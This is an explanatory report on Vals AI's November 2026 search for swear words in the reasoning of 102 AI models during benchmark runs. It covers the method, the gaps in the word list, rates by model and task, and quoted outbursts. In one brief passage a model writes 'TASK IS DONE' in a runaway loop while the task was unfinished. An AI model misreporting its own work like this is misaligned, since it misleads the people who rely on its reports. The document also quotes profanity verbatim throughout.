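# Swearing in AI Reasoning: The Vals AI Counts of November 2026

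## What was searched, and by whom

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI searched text that 102 AI models had written during 200,353 attempts at benchmark tasks, and found English swear words in the text of fourteen models. All fourteen came out on or after 16 July 2026. Most of the swearing came from two models by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, MiMo V2.6 Pro and MiMo V2.6 Flash, and from Inkling 2 Small, by the American company Thinking Machines. Even MiMo V2.6 Pro, which swore most often, did so in only 8.2% of its attempts. The figures come from *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), a Vals AI blog post by Connor Frank.

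### How an agent works through a task

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns and uses tools, often a command line where it can run programs and read or change files. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, and a step is one turn of the model within a run.

In rs-archive-clone, one of the tasks in Vals AI's collection, the agent has to rebuild a data-recovery tool by testing a reference copy and matching its behaviour. A step starts with reasoning, which is text the model writes to itself before it acts or answers. For example, it might note that a damaged file should make the tool stop with a particular error code. The model then makes a tool call, such as a command to run both programs on a damaged file. Software around the model runs the command and returns the tool result. In one run by Ember-1, a model from the company Fireworks, the rebuilt copy kept stopping with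 code 71 where the reference stopped with code 72. The model reads a result like that at its next step, reasons about the mismatch, changes its program and tests again.

The cycle repeats until the agent submits its work or the accumulated text fills the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. At some point, usually at the end, the agent writes a message, which is text for the user. The benchmark then marks the attempt as passed or failed. A few runs have no mark, so this report uses the term "graded runs" when discussing success.

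For *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the first of its two posts on the subject, Vals AI read 2,655 runs by that model. Of these, 370 lasted 500 steps or more, and on the five benchmarks with the longest runs, the averages ranged from 338 to 1,180 steps. A user who sees only the final message sees a tiny part of what the model wrote.

Vals AI searched the reasoning and the messages but not the tool calls or the tool results. Leaving out the results makes sense, since a swear word in a file the agent happens to open was written by someone else. But the model also writes the tool calls, so the count would miss a swear word in a comment in the code it is writing.

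### Who can read the reasoning

A model's reasoning is ordinary text, like its answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains how the two are separated in GPT-OSS, a family of models whose files OpenAI has made public. OpenAI trained these models to write their scratch work first, after a marker that labels it as analysis, and then the answer, after a marker that labels it as final. A small program detects the markers and sends the two parts to different places. The separation therefore depends on trained behavior, which can fail. Ronacher describes older models that, with their reasoning switched off, typed their thoughts into the command line and sent them to a destination that discards whatever it receives. Any swearing in such thoughts would be in a tool call, and Vals AI did not search tool calls.

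Whether an outsider can read a model's scratch work depends mostly on who runs the model. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model and read everything it writes. Other developers keep the weights private and let customers reach the model only through an API, an interface that passes text to the developer's servers and back. The developer of such a closed model decides what to send back, and often sends only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Ronacher presumes that a second, simple model does the redacting and summarising.

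This matters for a count of swear words because a search of a summary covers only the second model's prose, which can be polite even when the original reasoning was not.

A model with closed weights can still show its reasoning, as Inkling 2 Small did. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model launched on 5 November with closed weights, which the company intended to publish the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Vals AI published its results on 6 November, having used the model through Thinking Machines' API at default settings. It quoted the model's reasoning verbatim, along with reasoning from MiMo V2.6 Pro, Ember-1, and Kimi K3, on which Ember-1 is based. Readers can open the complete run for all but one of the quotations in the 102-model post.

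A zero is harder to interpret for the rest of the 102 models. Of the 44 models released before 16 July, 23 had fewer than 20 million characters of reasoning each for Vals AI to search, which it considers too little to mean much. Although 20 million characters is about forty novels, those 23 models made about 22,900 runs between them, so the average was at most about 20,000 characters a run. Some of the runs that contain swearing are far longer. A low total could mean that the provider withholds reasoning, that the model writes little of it, or that there were fewer runs. Swearing could have been hidden from Vals AI only in the first case.

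### Vals AI and its benchmarks

Vals AI builds benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results, and uses them to compare models from competing developers. Its home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, emphasizes economically valuable work such as finance and software, and risks such as cybersecurity. The company runs all its own evaluations and makes many of the benchmarks in-house. Besides ranking models by score, cost and speed, it offers reports on particular AI applications, a section on government work and something called Vals Smith.

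The benchmarks that Vals AI names test whether an agent can rebuild a program, move code from one system to another, prepare taxes or do legal research. None of them concerns bad language, and the swearing appeared while agents were doing these tasks.

The search covered 102 models and 21 benchmarks. Vals AI read every run on seven public benchmarks: ProgramBench, Terminal-Bench 4, Terminal-Bench Science, SWE-bench Multimodal, BioMysteryBench, IOI and Legal Agent. On the other fourteen, most of them private, it read each model's first pass through the tasks and published only counts. All the quotations therefore come from public benchmarks, where readers can check the context of a swear word. Readers have to take the private counts on trust.

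Half of the runs in which MiMo V2.6 Pro swore were on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, the agent receives a program's executable, the file that a computer runs, and a description of what the program does. It has to write a program that behaves the same way without seeing the source code, the readable text from which programmers produced that file. The original programs are mostly small utilities, such as srgn, which searches and edits source code; miniserve, a file server; and pixterm, which draws images in a terminal. Much of the difficulty is in small details. For example, if a user mistypes an option of the converter html-to-markdown, the original suggests a correction, and the agent has to work out which correction it will suggest for which mistake. The agent can run the original as often as it likes and see that its own version is still wrong, but it cannot look up why. Each of the main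 models made about 200 runs on this benchmark.

Terminal-Bench 4 consists of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. One is the data-recovery tool described above. Another is repairing a program that scores risks, and a third is recovering a model's training data from a training run that had gone slightly wrong. Terminal-Bench Science has the same kind of tasks for research problems, such as modelling a crack in silicon, finding an asteroid's orbit, and locating the damage in a plate from a single guided-wave inspection.

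Both benchmarks are hard, and models usually fail the tasks whether or not they swear. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) measured 13% for that model on Terminal-Bench 4, against 30% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. On Terminal-Bench Science, Thinking Machines reported 5.7% for Inkling 2 Small, 8.1% for Kimi K3, and 12.9% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest score in its comparison.

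### The models

Inkling 2 Small prompted the search. Despite its name, it has 594 billion parameters (another word for weights), though it uses only 17 billion of them at a time. Artificial Analysis found that it produced about 150,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words in which models read and write, for each task in the firm's general index. Its predecessor, Inkling Small, produced about 37,000. Any given word has more chances to appear in four times as much text, so counts per run are not quite comparable between the two models.

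Xiaomi makes MiMo V2.6 Pro and a smaller model, MiMo V2.6 Flash. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) dates the Pro version's release to September. The Pro version swore the most in the count, but it is a strong model. On 6 October it was fifth in the list on Vals AI's home page, with 55.2% on the company's overall index, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%.

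Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and was released on 16 July 2026. All the swearing in the count dates from that day onward. Ember-1 is a research preview that Fireworks made by training K3 further, with the stated aim of matching K3's results using about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. The two models are useful to compare because one was made directly from the other. Vals AI found that Ember-1 swore in a larger share of its runs than K3 did.

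The other nine of the fourteen listed models are several versions of DeepSeek V4 and V4.1, two of GLM 5.3, and one each of Hy4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Mistral Large 4. Swear words appeared in fewer than one in two hundred of each model's runs.

### From a blog post to the press

Frank's first post, on 6 November, covered only Inkling 2 Small, on 13 benchmarks. Its headline figure was that the model had written "fuck" in 50 of the 2,655 runs. The headline rates in the 11 November post, which covered all 102 models, are for any swear word on a longer list. Inkling 2 Small's rate is therefore 1.9% by the first measure and 4.8% by the second.

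The Economist covered the story on its website on 18 November. The article ran in the print edition of 21 November as "Bad Language Models", according to the source list in Wilton's *Sweary AI* (2026). TechSpot, a technology news site, followed on 23 November, and Wilton's piece appeared on 26 November on Strong Language, a blog about swearing. ExtremeTech had published a report by 29 November, when LampLighter (2026), in *Newer AI Models Swear Like Sailors, Study Finds*, copied part of it into a reader forum.

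The figures in TechSpot, Wilton's piece and the ExtremeTech extract all come from Vals AI, so they are not independent confirmation, and some details changed in the retelling. TechSpot wrote of models "trained after July 2026", but Vals AI had sorted them by release date, and a model released on 16 July had finished its main training before then. According to the passage that LampLighter copied, fourteen models "frequently used swear words", but ten of them had sworn in 0.5% of their runs or fewer.

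## The count across 102 models

Vals AI searched the reasoning and messages from each model's runs for a list of English swear words. A run with at least one match counts as a swearing run. A model's rate is the share of its runs that are swearing runs. For MiMo V2.6 Pro, that is 267 out of 3,247, or 8.2%.

Vals AI counted runs that contained swearing instead of individual swear words, which keeps a few extreme runs from deciding how the models rank. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" 316 times, but 241 of those came from two runs in which it got stuck repeating itself. The other 48 runs with the word averaged fewer than two uses each. Ember-1 wrote it 15 times, ten of them in a single run.

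### The word list

The counting rules come from the first post, on Inkling 2 Small, and Vals AI applied them unchanged to the other 101 models. It counted "fuck" and variants such as "fucking" separately from all other swearing. The count of other swearing covers eleven terms: "shit", "bullshit", "bitch", "bastard", "pissed", "goddamn", "asshole", "dickhead", "wtf", "omfg" and "FFS".

These eleven count only as whole words, because a search for the letters "shit" would also match "mishit", a badly struck ball. This rule is presumably why "bullshit" has its own entry. Read literally, it also excludes "shitty".

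Agents on these benchmarks write mostly about software, and sometimes about biology, and both fields have names that look like swearing. Vals AI therefore excluded matches that were code or names:

- "Brainfuck" and "boolfuck" are programming languages.
- "FucK" is a gene. In bacteria, it carries the instructions for an enzyme that helps to break down the sugar fucose.
- WTF-8 is a way of encoding text.
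- FFS is also a file system in UEFI firmware, the software that starts up a computer.
- Bastarda is a typeface.

Vals AI counts "FFS" only when it is an exclamation. A plain search for the three letters can't determine that, so a person or another program had to check the surrounding text. Vals AI doesn't explain in its rules how it did this, but it does admit one mistake, which is that it still counts a "wtf" inside a piece of test code as swearing.

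A related problem is that the count could include runs that mention a swear word without using it as one. If an agent is repairing a profanity filter, its reasoning may well contain the words the filter is supposed to catch. The exclusions for code and names would remove some of these cases, but a sentence that discusses the word in ordinary English could still be counted. Such an error hardly matters for a model with 267 swearing runs, but it could matter a lot for a model with only one.

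### What the list leaves out

Most of the other errors go in the opposite direction and make the counts too low.

Vals AI did not count censored spellings such as "F\*CK", which Inkling 2 Small and MiMo V2.6 Pro sometimes use. In one ProgramBench run, Inkling 2 Small wrote "F\*CK" 787 times and the full word five times. Counting the censored form would have raised the model's total from 316 uses to at least 1,103. It would not have changed the model's rate on that run's account, because the five uncensored uses already made it a swearing run. A run that contains only censored swearing counts as clean.

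Another gap is that the rules do not mention stretched spellings. Wilton quotes a run in which Inkling 2 Small wrote "FUUUCK", which a search for "fuck" would miss.

The list leaves out some swear words entirely. It includes "goddamn" but not "damn", "crap", "hell" or "piss", and it counts "what the fuck" and "wtf" but not "what the hell". It has almost no British swearing, omitting "bloody", "bollocks", "arse" and "wanker". A model could use these missing words repeatedly and still be among the 88 that Vals AI lists at zero.

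Linguists who study swearing use much longer lists. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f*ck’* describes a study of more than 1.7 billion words of online text from 20 English-speaking regions, in which researchers identified 597 forms of swear words, including acronyms such as "wtf" and creative spellings such as "4rseholes". Many of the 597 are probably rare, so a list of twelve entries doesn't necessarily miss nearly all swearing. But it catches more of the swearing by models that swear like Inkling 2 Small, the model for which Vals AI wrote the rules.

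The largest gap in the search is probably swearing in languages other than English. Ten of the fourteen models that swore come from Chinese companies: four versions of DeepSeek, two of MiMo, two of GLM, Kimi K3 and Hy4. Models trained on a lot of Chinese text sometimes switch to Chinese in their reasoning, even when the task is in English. The search would miss 他妈的 (*tamade*, a common curse that literally means "his mother's"). It would also miss *merde* from the French company Mistral's model.

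Adding Chinese words to the list would require a program that first divides the text into words, because the whole-word rule depends on spaces and Chinese has none between words. A simple search for 操 (*cao*), one of the most common Chinese swear words, would produce many false matches because it is also the first character of 操作, "operation", which appears constantly in writing about software.

The published rates are best read as minimums, because some swearing is missed due to the word list, the language a model reasons in, and the tool calls that were not searched. The shortfall could differ between models. Comparing two models that both reason in English is safer than comparing one that does with one that often switches languages.

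### Rates by model

The table shows the results for all fourteen models. The run counts for the top five come from Vals AI, except for the two marked "about", which are estimates from the published percentages. The last column counts the runs in which the model wrote "fuck" or a variant.

| Model | Swearing runs | Share of runs | Runs with "fuck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 267 of 3,247 | 8.2% | 27 |
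| Inkling 2 Small | about 127 of 2,655 | 4.8% | 50 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 136 of about 3,020 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Ember-1 | 31 of 1,676 | 1.8% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 of 3,771 | 0.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | | 0.4% | 1 |
| Hy4 Preview | | 0.3% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | | 0.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | | 0.2% | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | | 0.2% | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | | 0.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | | 0.06% | 0 |
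| GLM 5.3 | | 0.05% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | | 0.04% | 0 |
| 88 other models | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Some of the differences between models could easily be due to chance. Inkling 2 Small is 0.3 percentage points ahead of MiMo V2.6 Flash, but with about 3,000 runs each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 0.6 points. MiMo V2.6 Pro's lead of 3.4 points over Inkling 2 Small is far too large for chance to explain.

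The figures at the bottom of the table are less reliable. The models in the search averaged about 2,000 runs each, and one swearing run in 2,000 is 0.05%. So the last three models probably swore in one or two runs each, and a single false match, like the "wtf" in the test code, would be enough to put a model on the list.

A model can also be missing from the list by luck. A model that swears in 0.05% of its runs, like GLM 5.3, has a better than one-in-three chance of never swearing in 2,000 runs. Some of the 88 models at zero may therefore swear as often as the last few models on the list. A model that swore as often as Kimi K3, however, would almost always have at least one match in 2,000 runs. The count is strong evidence that about five models swear more than the rest, but the total of fourteen is much less certain and could easily have been ten or twenty.

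TechSpot and the Belarusian news site Хартия'97, in *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026), both wrote that the 88 models avoided even "WTF". Vals AI had little reasoning from some of these models, so "avoided" may overstate the result.

### "Fuck" and "wtf"

The ranking of the models depends on which words are counted. MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks first when all the words on the list are counted. When only "fuck" is counted, Inkling 2 Small ranks first, with the word appearing in 1.9% of its runs, followed by MiMo V2.6 Pro at 0.8% and Ember-1 at 0.4%.

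MiMo V2.6 Flash's position depends most on which words are counted. It is almost level with Inkling 2 Small when all the swear words are included, but nearly all its swearing is "wtf", and it wrote "fuck" only once in about 3,000 runs. Kimi K3's swearing is also nearly all "wtf". It wrote "fuck" in one of the 19 runs in which it swore.

"Wtf" is also the swear word MiMo V2.6 Pro uses most. Vals AI counted 1,944 uses, about ten times as many as for the next model. Only one in ten of MiMo's runs that contain swearing includes "fuck", compared with about four in ten for Inkling 2 Small.

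The last column of the table shows which model uses the crudest language. Many people type "wtf" without thinking of it as swearing, and readers who don't consider it a swear word can discount most of the two MiMo models' results. As a possible sign that a model is stuck, "wtf" may be just as useful as "fuck", and it is much more common. Across all 102 models, only 86 runs contain "fuck", or about one in 2,300.

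Vals AI's rules list "WTF" under other swearing. Wilton's account of these results mistakenly says that the rules include it among the variants of "fuck". The results would make no sense if they did, because Vals AI says that six models wrote "fuck" and that Kimi K3 nearly always went no further than "wtf".

The models wrote "wtf" much more often than "fuck", although Wilton also calls "fuck" by far the most common swear word in their text. MiMo V2.6 Pro alone wrote "wtf" 1,944 times. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" 316 times, Ember-1 wrote it 15 times, and three other models wrote it once each. The remaining uses of "fuck" are by MiMo V2.6 Pro, which wrote it in only 35 steps. Counting runs does not support Wilton's claim either, since most runs with swearing do not contain "fuck".

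Three smaller slips in the same article are worth correcting because other writers may copy them:

- "Fuck" was not the "swear word of choice" of six models. Six models wrote it, but three of the six did so in just one run.
- The programming language is "boolfuck", not "Bookfuck".
- Wilton presents words such as "dickhead" and "bastard" as examples of what the models wrote. They are words that Vals AI searched for, and their presence on the list does not mean that any model used them.

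TechSpot's description, of "fuck" and its variants plus a small set of milder outbursts, is accurate.

### Which tasks produce swearing

The rates in the table are averages over very different kinds of work. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 of its 198 runs (67%) on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark, and in 134 of its 3,049 other runs (4.4%). MiMo V2.6 Flash swore in 98 of its 200 ProgramBench runs (49%) and in 38 of its roughly 2,800 other runs (about 1.3%).

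So a person who uses MiMo V2.6 Pro for other work can expect swearing about half as often as the headline figure suggests, though the rate varies with the work. Vals AI reports that the model swore in 42 of 260 runs (16%) on Code Migration, a private benchmark in which agents move code from one system to another, and in 19 of 198 (10%) on Terminal-Bench 4. Without those two benchmarks and ProgramBench, it swore in 73 of 2,591 runs, or 2.8%.

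MiMo V2.6 Pro's lead does not come from having made more of its runs on the benchmarks that produce the most swearing. Swearing rates differ widely between benchmarks, and the models did not all make the same runs. MiMo V2.6 Pro made 260 on Code Migration, for example, and Inkling 2 Small made 60. But if MiMo V2.6 Pro's runs had been divided between ProgramBench, Code Migration, Terminal-Bench 4 and everything else in the same proportions as Inkling 2 Small's, its rate would have been about 8.5%, slightly higher than its actual rate. This calculation is rough because it treats all the other benchmarks as one group.

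For Inkling 2 Small, Vals AI published a full breakdown by benchmark, though only for "fuck":

| Benchmark | Runs with "fuck" | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 20 | 200 | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 5 | 70 | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 9 | 198 | 4.5% |
| SRE Bench | 10 | 262 | 3.8% |
| Code Migration | 2 | 60 | 3.3% |
| EMB | 1 | 102 | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2 | 479 | 0.4% |
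| BioMysteryBench | 1 | 269 | 0.4% |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | 0 | 449 | 0% |
| Legal Research | 0 | 208 | 0% |
| Tax Agent Bench | 0 | 193 | 0% |
| CyberBench | 0 | 115 | 0% |
| Vibe Code Bench | 0 | 50 | 0% |

ProgramBench is at the top here too, but it dominates less. It accounts for 40% of Inkling 2 Small's runs with "fuck", and without it the model's rate falls from 1.9% to 1.2%. The gap between Inkling 2 Small and MiMo V2.6 Pro is also narrower on ProgramBench than in the totals. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 20 of its 200 runs there and MiMo V2.6 Pro in 13 of 198, a difference that could be due to chance.

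Some zeros in the table are more informative than others. Inkling 2 Small made 850 runs on finance, law and tax without writing "fuck" once. At its average rate, about 16 of those runs would have contained the word, so the absence is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same rate would have produced only about two runs with the word on CyberBench and one on Vibe Code Bench, so a zero on either means little.

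The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *ИИ начал использовать нецензурную лексику при выполнении сложных задач* (2026) that swearing was almost absent from legal, tax and financial tasks across the models in the search.

Models may swear less in legal, tax and finance runs because the setting is professional, or because those runs are shorter. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" most often on the five benchmarks with the longest runs. It wrote the word in 29 of its 370 runs of 500 steps or more (7.8%) and in 21 of the 2,285 shorter ones (0.9%), none of which had fewer than 100 steps. Vals AI points out that run length and benchmark are correlated, so these figures cannot establish that length alone is responsible. For the same reason, they cannot establish that the subject is. Separating the two would require comparing long legal runs with programming runs of the same length.

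Outsiders can check only part of the count. Of Inkling 2 Small's 50 runs with "fuck", 37 were on public benchmarks, and Vals AI's chart links to each of those runs. The other 13 were on private benchmarks, most of them on SRE Bench.

### How much comes from a few models

Хартия'97 reports 635 runs with swearing. That is 0.3% of the 200,353 runs, or about one in 315. K-News' *Искусственный интеллект чаще начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026), published five days later on a Kyrgyz news site, gives the same figure, but it describes the same search and so is not a second count.

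The top three models account for about 530 of the 635 swearing runs, or 83%, but only about 4.5% of all runs. MiMo V2.6 Pro had 267 swearing runs, MiMo V2.6 Flash had 136, and Inkling 2 Small had about 127, based on a rate of 4.8% over 2,655 runs.

The least certain part of this estimate is the run count for Inkling 2 Small. That count, 2,655, comes from the first post, and Vals AI may have included more runs by the second. Each additional hundred runs at the same rate would add about five swearing runs and raise the share by less than one percentage point.

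The total of 635 comes from press reports, but it is consistent with the rest of the data. Subtracting the counts for Ember-1, Kimi K3 and the top three models leaves about 55 swearing runs for the other nine models on the list. At their published rates, those nine would have needed an average of about 3,300 runs each to produce that many, which is close to the run totals for MiMo V2.6 Pro and Kimi K3.

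Among the 99 models outside the top three, swearing appeared in about 105 of roughly 191,000 runs, or one in 1,800. Ember-1 and Kimi K3 produced nearly half of the runs with swearing.

Swearing was most concentrated in the two MiMo models' runs on ProgramBench. These 398 runs were 0.2% of all the runs that Vals AI searched, but they included 231 of the 635 runs with swearing, or 36%.

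## What single runs show

Vals AI quoted only a small fraction of the 635 swearing runs. Nearly all the excerpts come with the task the model was working on when it swore, and many also come with what had just gone wrong. They are poor evidence of how typical those situations are, because people who pick examples tend to prefer memorable ones.

Single runs don't establish what causes the swearing. Many of the outbursts come straight after a failed check, but agents on these benchmarks fail checks all the time and hardly ever swear. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "fuck" in only 35 steps across 3,247 runs. To find out whether failed checks lead to swearing, someone would have to compare how often agents swear after failed checks with how often they swear after successful ones.

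### Failed checks

The MiMo models swore most on ProgramBench, a benchmark that produces many failed checks. According to *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), hidden tests decide the result, with a median of 770 per program. The agent has no internet access and can't take the original program's file apart, so it has to guess the rule behind the program's output, try the guess on another input, and start again if the guess is wrong. The four models whose steps Yang and colleagues broke down spent 23% to 34% of their steps running or inspecting the original.

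MiMo V2.6 Pro went through this cycle while rebuilding srgn, the tool that searches and edits source code. It was trying to work out which words the original tool capitalizes. When one result was apparently the reverse of what the model had seen for the text "xa.by", it wrote "WTF!!!!" Two steps later, on the same problem, it wrote "WHAT THE FUCK IS SPECIAL ABOUT 'by'". One step after that, the original left a "q" in lower case, and the model wrote "I'm LOSING MY MIND."

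The "by" may be in lower case because a program capitalized the title and followed the usual English convention of leaving short words in lower case. This would not explain the "q".

On html-to-markdown, the same model was trying to predict which option the converter suggests when a user mistypes one. Programs often do this by scoring how similar two words are and suggesting the best match if its score is high enough. The model seems to have been looking for the scoring formula. Two of its test words, "onus" and "oooo", scored 14, but only one passed. It wrote "INCONSISTENT", gave the two results, and added "FUCK FUCK FUCK."

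The problem on miniserve, the file server, was a label showing a file's age. An age of 157.99 seconds is 2.63 minutes, which rounds to 3, but the original displayed 2. The model called this case "the bane". The obvious explanation is that the original drops the fraction instead of rounding, but the excerpt doesn't show whether the model had already ruled that out.

Vals AI reports that when MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "fuck", it was usually right after a check failed. This is better evidence than the excerpts because it covers all 27 runs with the word, but Vals AI says only "usually" and doesn't give a figure.

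Other models swore in similar situations on Terminal-Bench 4. On the data-recovery task, Ember-1 wrote "FUCK. solvefail AGAIN." after the mismatch between codes 71 and 72 turned up on a test case it called "solvefail". On another run, Kimi K3 wrote "SO-0002 = 8. STILL 8!!! WTF." Vals AI doesn't name the task for that run, so it is hard to say more than that a value had not changed when the model expected it to.

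Two models wrote "fuck" on each of two Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote it on the data-recovery task too, after wrongly predicting a pattern of bits. Ember-1 and Inkling 2 Small wrote it on risk-scorer-replay, a task to repair a risk-scoring program.

The overlap between the tasks on which Ember-1 and Inkling 2 Small swore could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that these tasks are unusually infuriating. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists 75 tasks, and eight were removed for version 4, which leaves about 67. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in nine runs on this benchmark. If those runs were on nine different tasks, and Ember-1 had sworn on two tasks chosen at random, the chance of at least one match would be about one in four.

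### Mistakes, breakthroughs and giving up

Inkling 2 Small's most quoted outburst came on a Terminal-Bench Science task to model a crack in silicon. Its jobs kept dying for no apparent reason. It then found that its own cleanup command had been stopping them and wrote, "RAM0 NEVER MYSTERIOUSLY DIED — I KILLED IT MYSELF!!!" RAM0 is presumably its name for one of the jobs.

Ember-1 made a similar discovery on the risk-scoring task. It had found a bug in the programs it had written to process the data. In the excerpt Wilton quotes, the model lists six things to rebuild, then writes: "ALL h2d files are polluted in clamp regions!!! FUCK. This explains some errors."

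In both of these runs, the model swore just as it found out what was wrong. The discovery was bad news about the work so far, but it also meant the model could now fix the problem. A person who treats swearing as a sign that an agent needs help might interrupt just when the agent has worked out what to fix.

Sometimes the discovery seems to be entirely good news. Inkling 2 Small wrote "HOLY SHIT. FINALLY I UNDERSTAND THE TASK." at step 564 of 707 on the task to recover the training data behind a flawed training run. By its own account, then, it had spent about 80% of the run without understanding the task. Vals AI says only that the model believed this was a breakthrough. Wilton quotes a similar line from another of the model's runs: "HOLY SHIT. THE OUTPUT DIFFERS PER LAYER."

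Inkling 2 Small also swore when it gave up. The task was to find the damage in a plate using a single guided-wave inspection. Guided waves are vibrations that travel along the plate, and damage scatters some of them. Inspectors often compare the recording with an earlier one from the undamaged plate, but the task's name, baseline-free-localization, suggests the agent had no earlier recording. At step 514 of 527 the model wrote "FUCK. SUBMIT. DONE. IT'S NOT WORKING. NOTHING WORKS." It then carried on for another twelve steps.

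Giving up is a normal way for a difficult run to end, because the agent usually decides when to stop. In 1,800 ProgramBench runs by nine earlier models, Yang and colleagues found that the agent submitted its work voluntarily 98.1% of the time, although no submission passed every test. The science tasks are also deliberately hard. According to Terminal-Bench, reviewers looked for tasks that leading systems could not already solve easily, and only 70 of 920 proposals were included in the first release. The strongest model in the first results solved 30%. Agents probably get stuck less often on everyday work than on these tasks.

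At least one older case comes from outside the search. TechSpot describes a bug report from December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude abandoned a coding challenge with the words "fuck this. I've done everything I can." The challenge was broken, so stopping may have been the right decision. TechSpot doesn't specify the version of Claude.

### Calm swearing and self-censorship

Some swearing is slang rather than an outburst. While rebuilding tui-journal, a journaling app for the terminal, MiMo V2.6 Pro stopped trying to match the original's layout column by column and wrote, "I'll stop pixel-fucking: mine is structurally sound". The word means fussing over tiny visual details, and the rest of the sentence is a reasonable judgment about what to leave unfinished. A word search counts this run the same way as the srgn run.

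Some models also censor themselves, though not consistently. On miniserve, MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "FUCK" in full and then "F\*CK" on the next line.

In the most extreme example, Inkling 2 Small wrote the censored form 787 times and the full word only five times. It was rebuilding pixterm, a tool that draws images in a terminal, and could not get the color of a pixel to match the original. At step 151 of 270, it produced a long row of censored words and then wrote, "FUCK. ENOUGH. LET ME JUST TEST THE FUCKING FORMULA ON THE COMPUTER". It had apparently been working through the formula in its reasoning instead of running it.

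It is unclear why a model would censor text it writes to itself. People write "F\*CK" to get past a filter or to avoid offending a reader, and neither reason applies here. The simplest guess is that both spellings are common in the text models learn from, but the excerpts contain no evidence for or against this.

### Runaway loops

In two of its runs, Inkling 2 Small got stuck repeating itself. One was on the Terminal-Bench Science task to find an asteroid's orbit. The model wrote a single reply of more than 500,000 characters, about as long as a novel, that repeated the same few sentences. One line reads "OK YEAH FUCK IT. TASK IS DONE." The task was unfinished, and the model kept looping for another 37 steps until it filled its context window.

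A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each one based on the text so far. If the last few pages repeat the same sentences, the most likely continuation is often another repetition, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. Once the model is in a loop, the number of swear words depends mainly on which sentences it repeats and how many more tokens it can write.

The giant reply contains some form of "fuck" 158 times, or about once every 3,000 characters, so most of the loop is not swearing. The rest of the run contains another 27, for a total of 185. The second runaway run, on the risk-scoring task, ended the same way and contains 56.

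Counting runs is a fairer way to compare models than counting words. Removing the two loops would cut Inkling 2 Small's uses of "fuck" by 76%, but the number of runs with the word would only fall from 50 to 48.

Word counts also depend heavily on spelling rules. If forms censored with an asterisk were included, the asteroid run's share of Inkling 2 Small's uses would drop from 59% to 17%, and the pixterm run would become the largest source, with 72%.

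Wilton describes a milder case of repetition, in which Inkling 2 Small kept writing "THE RESULT IS THE RESULT" at the end of one failed run, with a stretched-out swear word nearby. He calls the text around some of the swearing incoherent, but notes that the context often makes sense, as in Ember-1's list of things to rebuild.

Counting runs gives a run with one "wtf" the same weight as a run with 185 uses of "fuck". Longer runs also have more chances to include a swear word.

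### Early and late swearing

Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 112 steps, and 95 of them (85%) came in the second half of a run. MiMo V2.6 Pro usually wrote it earlier. 24 of its 35 steps with the word (69%) came in the first half, often within the first few dozen steps.

The two runaway runs could inflate Inkling 2 Small's figure, since a loop at the end of a run can produce many late steps with the same word. But each of the other 48 runs must supply at least one of the 112 steps, so the two loops can account for at most 64. Even if all 64 were in the second half, the other runs would still have more late steps than early ones, 31 to 17, though this margin is much smaller than in the full count.

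MiMo V2.6 Pro's figure is less certain because it is based on only 35 steps. If each step were equally likely to fall in either half, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 11 would happen about one time in 25. Some of the steps come from the same run, which makes the evidence a little weaker. The figure also leaves out "wtf", which the model wrote far more often and might use at different points in a run.

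The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models. ProgramBench accounted for a similar share of each model's runs with "fuck", 13 of 27 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 20 of 50 for Inkling 2 Small.

A more plausible explanation is that the models work in a different order. Yang and colleagues found that Claude models kept switching between testing the original program and writing their own, while GPT 5.4 wrote nearly all its code in one step. A model that tests its guesses early will run into failed checks early. Readers could check in the public runs whether MiMo V2.6 Pro tests its guesses early more often than Inkling 2 Small.

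### Long runs

Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" mainly in long runs. Of the 50 runs with the word, none had fewer than 100 steps, 48 had at least 200, and 29 had at least 500. But more than nine in ten of all its runs with at least 500 steps did not contain the word.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the chance of a swear word were the same at every step, because a run of 1,000 steps gives the model ten times as many chances to swear as a run of 100. But the swearing would then be spread evenly over each run, whereas Inkling 2 Small's is concentrated in the second half. So for this model, something about the later part of a run seems to matter too. It could be the accumulated failures, the amount of text in the context window, or the kind of work an agent leaves until the end.

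The length of a run depends on the model as well as the task. Version 4 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours per task, but not every model uses all of it. On ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 868 commands per task, while GPT 5.4 issued a median of 17. A model that works like GPT 5.4 would usually finish long before the point where Inkling 2 Small starts to swear.

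## Older and newer models compared

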